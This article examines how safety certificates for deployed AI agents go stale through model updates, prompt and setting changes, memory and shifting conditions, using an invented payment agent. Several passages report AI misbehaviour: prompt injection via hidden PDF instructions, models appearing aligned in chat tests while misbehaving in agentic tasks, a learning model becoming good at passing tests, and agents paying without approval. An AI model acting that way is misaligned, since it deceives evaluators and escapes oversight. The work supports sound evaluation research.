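# Re-evaluating deployed AI agents over audit cycles, and when their safety certificates go out of date

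## What a safety certificate says about an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models, operate within an environment and take actions there. Besides producing text, an agent might send payments or change files, using software called tools, such as a link to a bank account. A mistaken action can cost money or destroy data, so organisations that buy or run agents may want an outside body to examine them. An agent that passes often receives a certificate. It then runs, sometimes for months, while its parts and surroundings change, and the certificate can go out of date before it expires. To tell whether this has happened, one first needs to know exactly what was certified, against which requirement, and on how much evidence.

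A safety certificate for an AI agent covers the whole system that runs, which is easy to mistake for the model alone. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a preprint proposing a method for evaluating deployed AI that nobody has yet validated empirically, calls this the configured system. It includes the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, workflow, safeguards and operating context. A model with excellent benchmark scores may still be deployed with a tool that moves money and an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. Suppose a payment agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. If one version has a spending limit that the bank enforces and another has no limit, they are two configured systems even though they use the same model, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

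ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO doesn't issue certificates itself; outside certification bodies do. The field's standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000, also defines a broader term, attestation. As reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, it means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Attestation is called a declaration when a supplier attests to its own product, and certification when an independent third party does. A note to the definition adds that this assurance does not in itself carry a contractual or legal guarantee. "Safe" becomes a requirement only when someone writes down what would count as a breach, so two agents with safety certificates may have met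 entirely different requirements.

### What the assessor examined

Certificates related to AI safety can cover, among other things, an organisation's management process, a product's tested performance, or an agent's behaviour within a stated scope.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for management processes. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to put policies and procedures in place across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the assessment covers the management system, the "organisation" may be a single department, and a new firm may seek certification before it is fully operational, provided that its procedures exist and are coherent. A company could therefore hold the certificate before its payment agent had paid any invoices. To conform,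 the company must assess the risks of its AI systems, choose controls and monitor whether they work, so it has probably considered the risk of unauthorised payments. However, the certificate does not show how many unauthorised payments the agent makes.

A performance test starts with the product. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three AI assessment schemes that the British Standards Institution (BSI), a certification body, announced on 14 October 2026. One tests applications that run on large language models, such as chatbots and summarisation tools. BSI tests the finished application with the customer's own data, prompts, retrieval system and guardrails, which comes close to Srivastava's configured system. The test can measure the correctness of answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality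 of summaries, and the customer receives an independent evaluation of results, strengths and weaknesses. These measures all concern text, so a payment agent could do well on every one of them and still pay the wrong account.

BSI's risk-management scheme examines how well a developer identifies, controls and manages the risks of one specific product. It draws on the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST and on the standard ISO/IEC 23894. Successful applicants receive a certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark. Like a performance test, the scheme covers a single product, but the assessor looks mainly at how people manage it. The remaining scheme, which BSI runs as a pilot, covers biometric systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. Until the authorities designate BSI as a notified body, with the legal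 power to carry out such assessments under the Act, this service helps customers prepare and yields no formal regulatory certification. The three schemes, which BSI launched on the same day, therefore provide an evaluation, a certificate and preparation for formal assessment, respectively. ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* reports that the German TÜV testing organisations plan something similar for 2027, with three certificates that customers can choose separately according to the system's use and risks.

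An agent's behaviour within a stated scope is the newest of the three objects and matters most for the payment agent. AIUC-1, a framework of more than 50 controls that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, directly addresses this behaviour. It covers risks such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI also offers to audit the customer's governance, policies and operational controls, while the scheme as a whole adds adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser points out that the framework does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools, data flows and deployment context. Zeltser advises buyers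 to find out which of these, and which model versions, the audit covered, because a scope as vague as "the agent" usually leaves out what the buyer will run. AIUC retests every quarter between annual audits, but Zeltser says the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest retest separately.

Zeltser worries more about incentives. AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that their own insurance business would bear the losses from a badly certified agent. This reply is persuasive only where a failure leads to an insurance claim. An agent that often breaks its rules but causes only small losses would cost the insurer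 little, and certification should still detect it. Srivastava grades evidence by how independent its producers are from those who build or operate the system, and reserves the top grade for an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. An auditor whom the vendor picks and who hopes for repeat business has trouble meeting that standard.

Feng and colleagues propose a different kind of certificate, an "autonomy certificate", which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Their scale has five levels, from a user who directs everything to a user who can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. The developer would submit a working agent and a written case that it stays at or below a given level, and a third party would run private evaluations before issuing the certificate. The certificate would hold for a particular model, set of prompts and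 tools, and operating environment. For the payment agent, it might establish that the agent asks a person before it sends money, but not how often the agent sends money to the wrong place after asking.

### One audit cycle

*IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against set criteria. An audit cycle is one round of this process, from collecting evidence to making a decision about the certificate.

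For the payment agent, a cycle might last three months. The assessor first gathers behavioural data, records of what the agent did in live operation or repeated tests: the invoices it read, the tools it called, the approvals it obtained and the payments it sent. A reviewer then compares these records with the requirement. Srivastava allows four verdicts on a claim: supported within stated bounds, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. Next, the assessor updates a safety score, a number that summarises the evidence and changes as more arrives. Finally, someone with the authority decides whether to keep the certificate, perhaps with new conditions, or withdraw it.

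Srivastava insists on separate records for the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision, so that none is mistaken for another. A perfect test result may rest on too few trials to support the claim, and a well-supported claim may still not justify letting the agent handle larger sums. He also refuses to compute an overall risk score, because good evidence in one area should not make up for missing evidence in another. This is a sound objection to safety scores that combine different risks, such as toxicity and payment errors, but it applies much less to a score that tracks one measured quantity, such as the rate of unauthorised payments, from one cycle to the next.

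An anomaly is an action or run that a monitor flags as unusual or as possibly breaking a rule. A violation is an action that a reviewer has confirmed broke a stated rule; in ISO/IEC 42001 terms, it would be a nonconformity, the non-fulfilment of a requirement. If a monitor flags the payment agent for paying a supplier at three in the morning, and a reviewer finds that the finance department had scheduled the payment, it is an anomaly but not a violation. A monitor can also miss a violation. For example, if the agent pays the right amount to the right supplier but skips a required approval, a monitor that checks only amounts and recipients won't flag it. Srivastava points out more generally that an agent's final output can be correct even though the steps towards it exceeded its authority.

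The anomaly rate is the number of anomalies divided by a stated number of opportunities:

anomaly rate = anomalies ÷ opportunities

An anomaly rate needs a stated denominator because the choice changes the figure a great deal. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, and a monitor flags 30 actions, each in a different task. The anomaly rate is 3% per task but 0.15% per tool call, and a vendor can truthfully quote the smaller figure. A violation rate counts confirmed violations instead of flagged actions, and it depends on the denominator in the same way. Neither rate measures harm. An unauthorised payment counts as a violation even if the bank blocks it, and a misdirected payment of ten euros counts the same as one of ten million.

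Both rates depend on records, and records can be missing. Audit completeness is the share of the agent's activity for which intact records exist and can be checked:

audit completeness = activity with intact, checkable records ÷ all activity

An agent with no violations on record and an audit completeness of 40% has a clean record for less than half of its work.

### What a clean test proves

Before an agent is deployed, it has no operating history, so its certificate is based on tests. The best possible result is a test run with no violations, which puts an upper bound on the violation rate but cannot show that the rate is zero.

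Suppose that the agent commits a violation on a fraction p of tasks. It gets through one task cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The assessor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance, sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solves:

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

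Srivastava gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate below three common thresholds: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. For more than a few dozen clean trials, the bound is approximately 3 divided by n, the number of trials. Making the threshold ten times stricter therefore takes about ten times as many tests, which is why certificates for very rare failures are hard to support with testing alone. If one trial fails, the assessor needs about 4,740 trials to bring the bound below 0.1%.

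The 95% describes the test procedure. An agent with a true rate of 1 violation per 1,000 tasks would get through a 3,000-task test without a violation about 5% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 2 per 1,000 would do so about once in 400 tests. The 95% is not the probability that this particular agent is under the limit, which would also depend on prior beliefs about the agent. The procedure also has to be run only once, with the threshold fixed in advance, as Srivastava requires. A developer whose agent is exactly at the limit, and who repeats the whole test until it comes out clean, has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

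Two assumptions carry the calculation. The trials must be independent, and they must come from the conditions in which the agent will work.

Test tasks are not independent if they resemble one another too closely. Suppose a tester writes 300 invoices and makes ten versions of each by changing the supplier's name and the amount. If the agent treats all ten versions alike, the 3,000 tasks hold only about 300 separate pieces of information, and the bound is close to 1% rather than 0.1%. The conditions of use are even harder to reproduce. Success on tidy invoices from known suppliers is weak evidence of how the agent will handle scanned invoices with handwritten corrections, or a fraudster who hides instructions in an attachment. Srivastava notes that how often people attempt misuse changes with the system and its controls, so for attacks there may be no fixed set of conditions to sample from.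 In that case, a clean run supports a claim only about the attacks the testers tried, with the effort they put in.

### The payment agent in numbers

The payment agent and its figures are invented. Before deployment, the agent completes 3,000 test tasks without an unauthorised payment. This puts the 95% upper bound on its rate of unauthorised payments at 0.0998%, just under 1 in 1,000. The test needed at least 2,995 clean tasks to get below that threshold. An assessor certifies the agent for "at most 1 violation per 1,000 tasks", where a violation is an unauthorised payment. The claim concerns the underlying rate, so two violations in one batch of 1,000 tasks would not refute it by themselves.

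The agent then handles 10,000 tasks in each quarterly cycle. At the certified limit, it would commit an average of 10 violations per cycle. Reviewers check every task in the first three cycles.

| Cycle | Tasks | Tasks with complete logs | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1 |

In cycle 4 the logs of 1,000 tasks are incomplete, so audit completeness falls to 90%, and reviewers found one violation in the 9,000 tasks they could check. The most likely cause of the jump in cycle 3 is a model update that took effect at the start of that cycle, since all 3,000 test tasks behind the certificate had run on the old model.

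## Why a certified agent may no longer match its certificate

In cycle 3, after an update to the payment agent's model, reviewers found 20 violations, twice the certified rate, but the certificate stayed the same. Critics of snapshot certification, which rests on evidence from one moment and takes no account of later behaviour, expect this to happen often. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence behind a certificate concerns one configured system under certain conditions.
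2. After certification, the system or the conditions change.
3. Some of these changes affect the property that the assessor certified.
4. The certificate stays in force, and nobody revises it to reflect the change.

If all of this holds, the certificate is stale, meaning that it is still in force but its evidence no longer supports its claim about the agent now running.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported findings do not automatically form a well-supported chain. They must concern the same object, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period, or separate evidence must bridge the differences. In one of his examples, sellers of legal-research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. The payment agent has a similar gap.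 Its test covered the old model on test invoices, while anyone who relies on the certificate in cycle 3 wants to know how the new model handles real ones. This gap doesn't show that the new model is worse. A certificate can be stale even if its claim is still true and the agent behaves better than it did in the test.

The other premises are matters of fact. If somebody kept records, one can look up whether the agent or its conditions changed. Finding out whether the change affected the certified property usually takes a new test. The scheme's rules determine whether the certificate stays as it was. An AIUC-1 certificate, for instance, does not change between annual audits. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a rule with no scheduled reassessment. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, the conformity assessment takes place once, when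 the product reaches the market, and again only after a "substantial modification."

Changes to deployed systems are easy to document. The argument depends mostly on how often those changes affect safety, which is much harder to establish.

### Updates behind an unchanged model name

Many agents reach their model through an API, which the agent's software uses to send requests to the provider's servers. Each request includes a model name. Some of these names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of "deepseek-chat", a name that DeepSeek has offered since May 2024. Over nineteen months, the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. An agent that used this name would have received new models without its owner changing any code.

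Such an update can change safety-related behaviour a great deal, as happened with ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who show signs of mania, psychosis or conspiratorial thinking. A second language model simulated the user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 opening prompts. Graders recorded helpful behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

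Kirgis and colleagues ran their tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from mid-August on the same 14 prompts, which came from SpiralBench, a benchmark by their co-author Paech. GPT-5 had the same API name both times, but it showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August and about the reverse in October.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes Kirgis and colleagues as having tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, but they ran only the October test themselves. Some difference in set-up might therefore have contributed to the reversal in GPT-5's results. However, GPT-4o went through the same comparison and scored about the same in both months, and a difference in set-up large enough to reverse GPT-5's results would probably have changed GPT-4o's as well. The sample is still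 small, with one conversation per prompt, and the grader for this comparison was a version of GPT-5.

The likely cause is an update that OpenAI released on 3 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Neither source links it to the reversal, but the timing and subject fit. On a set of deliberately difficult mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% for the August version to 92.6% for October's. On conversations about emotional dependence on the chatbot, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. A few results became slightly worse. The score on extremist content fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the hallucination rate on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI published these figures on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update.

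This update was mostly an improvement, so an assessor's report from September would have made the October model look worse than it was. A buyer might reject a system for a fault the provider had already fixed.

Changes of this kind have been happening for years. Kaplan describes an early comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, published in 2024, which found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked the same version the same questions again and found that its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Part of any difference between two tests is therefore due to randomness in the model's answers.

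### What outsiders can learn about updates

An assessor who wants to keep a certificate current needs to know when the provider changes the model and whether the provider repeats its safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall examined how much of this information is public. They covered nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, that run models from several developers.

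The scorecard has 29 questions, plus four more for hosts only. The 29 cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, the retirement of old models, the traceability of safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. One rater answered the questions using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score. The nine companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

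Six of the nine providers document substantial safety re-evaluations for major releases, and Mistral, DeepSeek and AI21 do not. This finding does not cover the smaller changes that providers make to existing models between releases.

| What the provider does publicly | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Maintains release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Repeats and republishes safety evaluations for major releases | 6 of 9 |
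| Documents a fixed version that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider trace the model served through the API to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The zero in the last row matters most for certificates, because it means that none of the nine companies lets an outsider verify that its API serves the system it evaluated. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which dated API version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Anthropic comes closest, since it names the fixed version that it evaluated, but an outsider still cannot verify that the API serves this version with the same prompt and filters. An assessor could try to check this by running tests, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict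 competitive use in ways that might cover it.

The scorecard measures disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall note that a low score means they found no public evidence, which is compatible with careful testing inside the company. A provider may well retest every small change and publish nothing. The assessor of a payment agent is in the same position either way, because a test that nobody outside the provider can see does not support the certificate.

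### Prompts, settings, tools and permissions

The organisation that runs an agent changes it too, often without changing the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it writes). Abraham and Bucknall list system prompts, safety filters, retrieval, tool access and routing between models among the parts that can alter behaviour on their own. For example, Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so customers of the two services get different behaviour from the same model. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT interface as through the API, although OpenAI's documentation presents the API version as a way to evaluate the chatbot's model.

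A prompt edit that looks trivial can make an agent behave unsafely. Suppose suppliers complain about late payments and someone in the finance department adds "pay urgent invoices the same day" to the payment agent's instructions. When the approver is on holiday, the agent has two conflicting instructions, and it may pay without approval. None of the 3,000 test tasks contained this conflict, so the clean test is weak evidence about how the agent will resolve it.

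New tools allow actions that were impossible during the test. If the payment agent gets a tool that updates suppliers' bank details, a fraudulent email that could previously have caused one wrong payment might redirect every later payment to that supplier. New permissions can make a certificate less reassuring even if it remains accurate. If the operator raises the agent's spending limit from €5,000 to €50,000, the certified rate of unauthorised payments might stay the same while the worst single loss becomes ten times as large.

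Settings are easy to overlook, and Kaplan gives the clearest evidence that they matter. He wanted to measure what he calls disposition drift, a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. He used 180 prompts, which a separate model wrote by paraphrasing 30 questions six ways each, to test whether a model declines options that would expand its resources or access beyond what its task needs. Another 180 prompts test whether the model accepts human oversight, and 35 harmful requests test whether it refuses them. A language model from a different family than his main test model classifies the answers, and hedged answers count as not aligned.

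Before looking for drift, Kaplan checked how large a difference his method would show when nothing had changed. In this null test, he ran every prompt twice on each of 40 combinations of model version and settings. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as chance alone would produce. Such a check is rare in this field, and without it one cannot tell whether a small change in a safety score is real.

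He then caused drift on purpose. He fine-tuned (further trained) a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of answers containing subtly harmful advice ranged from 0% to 100% across versions. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off to save time and money. The figures below show the percentage-point change in aligned answers to the self-interest questions, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

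| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers. An assessor could test this model properly with reasoning on and find no problem, but an operator who later switched reasoning off to cut costs would be running a model that behaves very differently. Even without harmful training, the model gave aligned answers about 95% of the time with reasoning on and about 85% with it off.

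These results show what can happen but give little indication of how often it happens in deployed agents. Kaplan used two small open models, caused the drift himself, and questioned the models in a chat, where they could not act. Chat results may not carry over to agents. He cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests while it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

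### Memory and learning

An agent may also change without anyone editing it. Many agents keep notes from earlier tasks and read them later. The payment agent might record that a manager always approves one supplier's invoices, and a few months later treat this note as a reason not to ask for approval. Its model, prompt and tools would be the same ones the assessor tested, but the test began with an empty memory.

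In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) tries to measure this kind of gradual change in multi-agent systems. The paper combines twelve measures into a stability index between 0 and 1, including how similar the agents' answers are to earlier ones, the order in which they call tools, and how often a person has to correct them. It uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions (interquartile range 52 to 114).

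The figure of 73 comes from 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled how agents behave and generated the labels for correct answers from the simulation's own parameters, so how fast the agents degrade depends on what he assumed about them. If the figure applied to deployed agents, a payment agent with 10,000 tasks per quarter would probably drift on its first day. Drift would start later under the stricter rule in his method section, which requires an index below 0.75 for three measurement windows in a row. The list of measures may be useful to somebody who monitors real agents, but the figure of 73 should not be used to set a re-evaluation schedule.

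Learning during deployment would be a more serious change than memory, because it alters the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. CodeBot learns that giving in after an objection usually satisfies the user. Over thousands of conversations, it refuses less and less, even though nobody attacked it or intended this result.

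An operator can delete a harmful note from an agent's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Frequent testing might not solve the problem either, because a model that learns from all its interactions also learns from its tests, and could become good at passing them without becoming safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative piece also acknowledges that frontier models do not yet learn continually at scale and may not for some time. Memory is therefore the more pressing concern for agents that run today.

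### When only the surroundings change

A new mix of tasks can raise an agent's violation rate even if the agent stays exactly the same. Suppose a payment agent wrongly pays 1 in 10,000 typed invoices and 1 in 100 handwritten ones. If 1% of its invoices are handwritten, it commits about 2 violations per 10,000 tasks:

9,900 × 0.0001 + 100 × 0.01 ≈ 2

If the company then takes over a business whose suppliers write invoices by hand, and their share rises to 20%, the number rises to about 21:

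8,000 × 0.0001 + 2,000 × 0.01 ≈ 21

This is about the size of the jump in cycle 3, so the reviewers would need to check that the agent was still processing the same kinds of invoices before attributing the jump to the model update.

New attacks have a similar effect and can appear at any time. Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents which search for security flaws have undermined certificates for ordinary digital products. A product may have no known exploitable flaws when it reaches the market, and a week later someone may use an AI agent to find one that was there all along, even though the assessment was correct when it was made. He cites an analysis of 3,549 vulnerabilities with exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 days in 2021, 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025.

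Some of his evidence is weaker than it appears, as he acknowledges. In a much-cited 2024 experiment, an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 real vulnerabilities when given a description of the flaw, but only 7% without one. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 7% shouldn't reassure anyone about current agents. He also has an interest in the conclusion, since his company, Alias Robotics, develops the kind of AI defence he recommends. He writes about products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, such as robots, and explicitly excludes the security of AI systems as products.

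The mechanism still applies to the payment agent. Suppose that in the fourth month, fraudsters discover a new way to hide instructions in a PDF. The 3,000 test tasks could not have included it, and the agent's real rate of unauthorised payments may rise even if nobody has changed it. More generally, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a finite assessment cannot bound what a system will do after observation ends.

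Requirements change as well. The reporting duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer may hold a 2025 certificate that accurately describes how its product performed against an older standard, and still have to meet duties that the assessor never considered. The evidence still supports the certificate's claim, so the certificate isn't stale in the strict sense, but the claim no longer covers everything a buyer or regulator needs to know.

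### Harmless changes and pinned versions

One objection to the snapshot argument is that most changes do no harm, and some evidence supports it. GPT-4o behaved about the same in August and October 2025, although GPT-5's results reversed. In Kaplan's experiment, fine-tuning on correct medical advice raised the share of aligned answers on self-interest only from 95.6% to 96.6%. He also tested the effect of harmful medical advice without fine-tuning, by placing 100 exchanges full of it in the conversation before each question. With reasoning on, this produced little or no drift.

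Voiding a certificate after every change would also be a mistake. If correcting a typo in the prompt required another 3,000 test tasks, operators would put off corrections, including security fixes, and the agents would become less safe.

However, someone has to find out which changes are harmless. The model with 75% harmful training answers seemed unaffected until Kaplan switched off its reasoning. Fine-tuning on correct advice looked harmless when tested for self-interest, but the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 87% to 79%. With only 35 requests, he could not tell whether this drop was real. A test that finds no change may simply be too small to detect one. The objection is therefore a better argument for agreeing in advance which changes call for a new test, as Abraham and Bucknall propose in outline, than for leaving certificates alone.

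Operators can prevent unexpected model updates by pinning the model, which means selecting a fixed version instead of an alias. Five of the nine providers document a way to do this. The host Replicate also identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from its files. An assessor who records the hash can later verify that the files are identical to those tested. If the payment agent's operator had pinned its model, the update in cycle 3 would have been a deliberate decision, with time to retest the agent beforehand.

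Pinning only keeps the model from changing. The operator can still change prompts, tools and permissions, and attackers can still find new methods. Providers also retire old versions. For example, Cohere withdrew a March 2024 version of its Command R model from its own API in September 2025, although AWS Bedrock continued to serve it until August 2026. A pinned model also keeps its faults. If an operator had been able to stay on the August version of ChatGPT's default model, the certificate would have remained accurate, but the product would have been much worse, with acceptable responses to the difficult mental-health cases only 27.3% of the time.

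### A process certificate that outlives its models

Much of this argument does not apply to a certificate for a management process, because the process can stay the same while the models change. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that these certificates do not certify any particular system as safe, lawful or fair. Replacing a model therefore need not make the certificate out of date.

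*Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced the first certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, on 25 March 2025. At the time, Copilot relied mainly on OpenAI's technology in a single-model setup, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. In March 2026, an external auditor completed what Microsoft calls a recertification and recorded no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement.

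Much had changed in between. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that GPT-5 had become the default model and that customers could also choose Anthropic's Claude models. Microsoft had added Copilot Studio, which customers use to build their own agents, so the certified management system now covered three AI systems instead of two. The company had also introduced a new method for identifying harms before release and closer review of higher-impact systems by senior staff.

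The certificate was still valid on its own terms. The certified process was supposed to deal with new models, and Microsoft says that outside model providers go through security and privacy reviews before it integrates their models. The auditor reviewed the management system again after the changes and found nothing wrong. Microsoft also used the annual audit to add Copilot Studio to the scope, which kept the certificate current in that respect. This all comes from Microsoft's account as reported in the trade press, and outsiders learn little from a clean audit about what the auditor checked.

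A customer learns much less from the certificate about how Copilot behaves. It would have remained valid even if GPT-5 had made Copilot more likely to follow malicious instructions in an email, as long as Microsoft had assessed the risk in the prescribed way. A process certificate can survive a change of model because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves, which also makes it weak evidence about that behaviour. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* describes the 2026 review as a surveillance audit and points out that it does not cover a customer's own content, permissions or agents. If a company builds its payment agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's certificate does not establish whether that agent pays the right people.

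Process certificates can also go out of date. A company under pressure to release a new model might skip its own risk review, and nobody outside the company would know until the next audit. A process may also become inadequate even if the company follows it exactly as certified. Mayoral-Vilches argues that a manufacturer can follow its procedure for security updates perfectly and still fix flaws too slowly, if attackers now exploit a flaw on the day it becomes public.

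## Binding the certificate to a configuration and setting the re-evaluation schedule

An operator will eventually change its agent, and many of the changes will be harmless. Before the certificate takes effect, the assessor and the operator therefore have to agree on which changes weaken or end it, and on when someone must re-examine the agent even if nobody has reported a change. Both decisions depend on a record of what the assessor tested, because people need that record to recognise later changes.

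### Recording what the assessor tested

Srivastava proposes an Evidence Validity Register, with one entry for each piece of evidence behind a decision to run the agent. An entry names the claim, the test and its logs, the test conditions, the date, the uncertainty and an owner. It also has a review date and, optionally, a date on which the evidence expires. Finally, it lists the exact version of each part of the system, which he calls configuration pins. For the payment agent, the pins might look like this:

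| Part | What the assessor writes down |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, dated version name, and a content hash if the weights are public |
| Settings | Whether the model reasons before it answers, and how random its answers are |
| Prompt | Full text of the instructions |
| Tools | Name and version of each tool, and the actions it allows |
| Permissions | Spending limit, who enforces it, and the accounts the agent can reach |
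| Data | Source of the supplier records, and who may edit them |
| Memory | Notes the agent had at the start of the test, and the rules for adding more |
| Safeguards | Payments that need approval, and filters on incoming text |
| Monitoring | Events that raise an alert, and who receives it |
| Conditions | Currencies, languages and the share of handwritten invoices |

Settings are an addition to Srivastava's list. They deserve their own line because Kaplan's fine-tuned model behaved much worse with its reasoning switched off.

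A version number is enough to identify parts that change only when someone edits them. Supplier records and the mix of invoices change every day, so the assessor can specify a range for them instead. If 1% of the test invoices were handwritten, the certificate might cover the agent as long as handwritten invoices stay below 2% of the total. If a takeover then raised the share to 20%, the operator would breach a condition of the certificate.

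The model entry is often the weakest, because an alias does not identify a version, and even relying on a dated name means trusting the provider not to change the model behind it.

### Voiding the certificate after any change

The simplest rule is strict binding, under which any change ends the certificate. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" that works this way. It contains the agent's operating limits, the test scenarios and their results, a verdict, a date and a cryptographic signature. The signature ties the certificate to a hash of the agent's code, its model version and the version of an ontology, a formal description of the industry's concepts and rules. The certificate becomes void if any of the three changes or when it reaches a maximum age.

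Including the ontology covers a case that other schemes tend to leave out. When a law changes, someone updates the ontology, and the certificate lapses even though the agent has not changed.

Strict binding also means that nobody has to guess which changes matter, which people do badly. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that screens new customers at a Vietnamese bank, in a trial where its decisions had no effect. It missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a rule for converting Vietnamese names dropped the accents. That fault was in the original set-up, but someone who edited such a rule after certification would probably have thought the edit too small to report.

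The drawback is that a hash doesn't show whether the change was a corrected typo or a new model, so the rule requires a full retest for either.

The rule can also be too lax. The three identifiers cover the code, the model and the ontology, so they may stay the same when another company changes a tool the agent uses, or when the bank raises the spending limit. If an identifier is an alias, it can stay the same even when the thing it refers to changes, and the rule will miss that change too.

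Tuan and Sanyal present strict binding as a design requirement, but their pilot study, which compared ways of generating test scenarios, did not test it. The pilot also showed that such certificates are far from practical, because they require the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements and the best method averaged 48.3%.

### Letting the effect depend on the change

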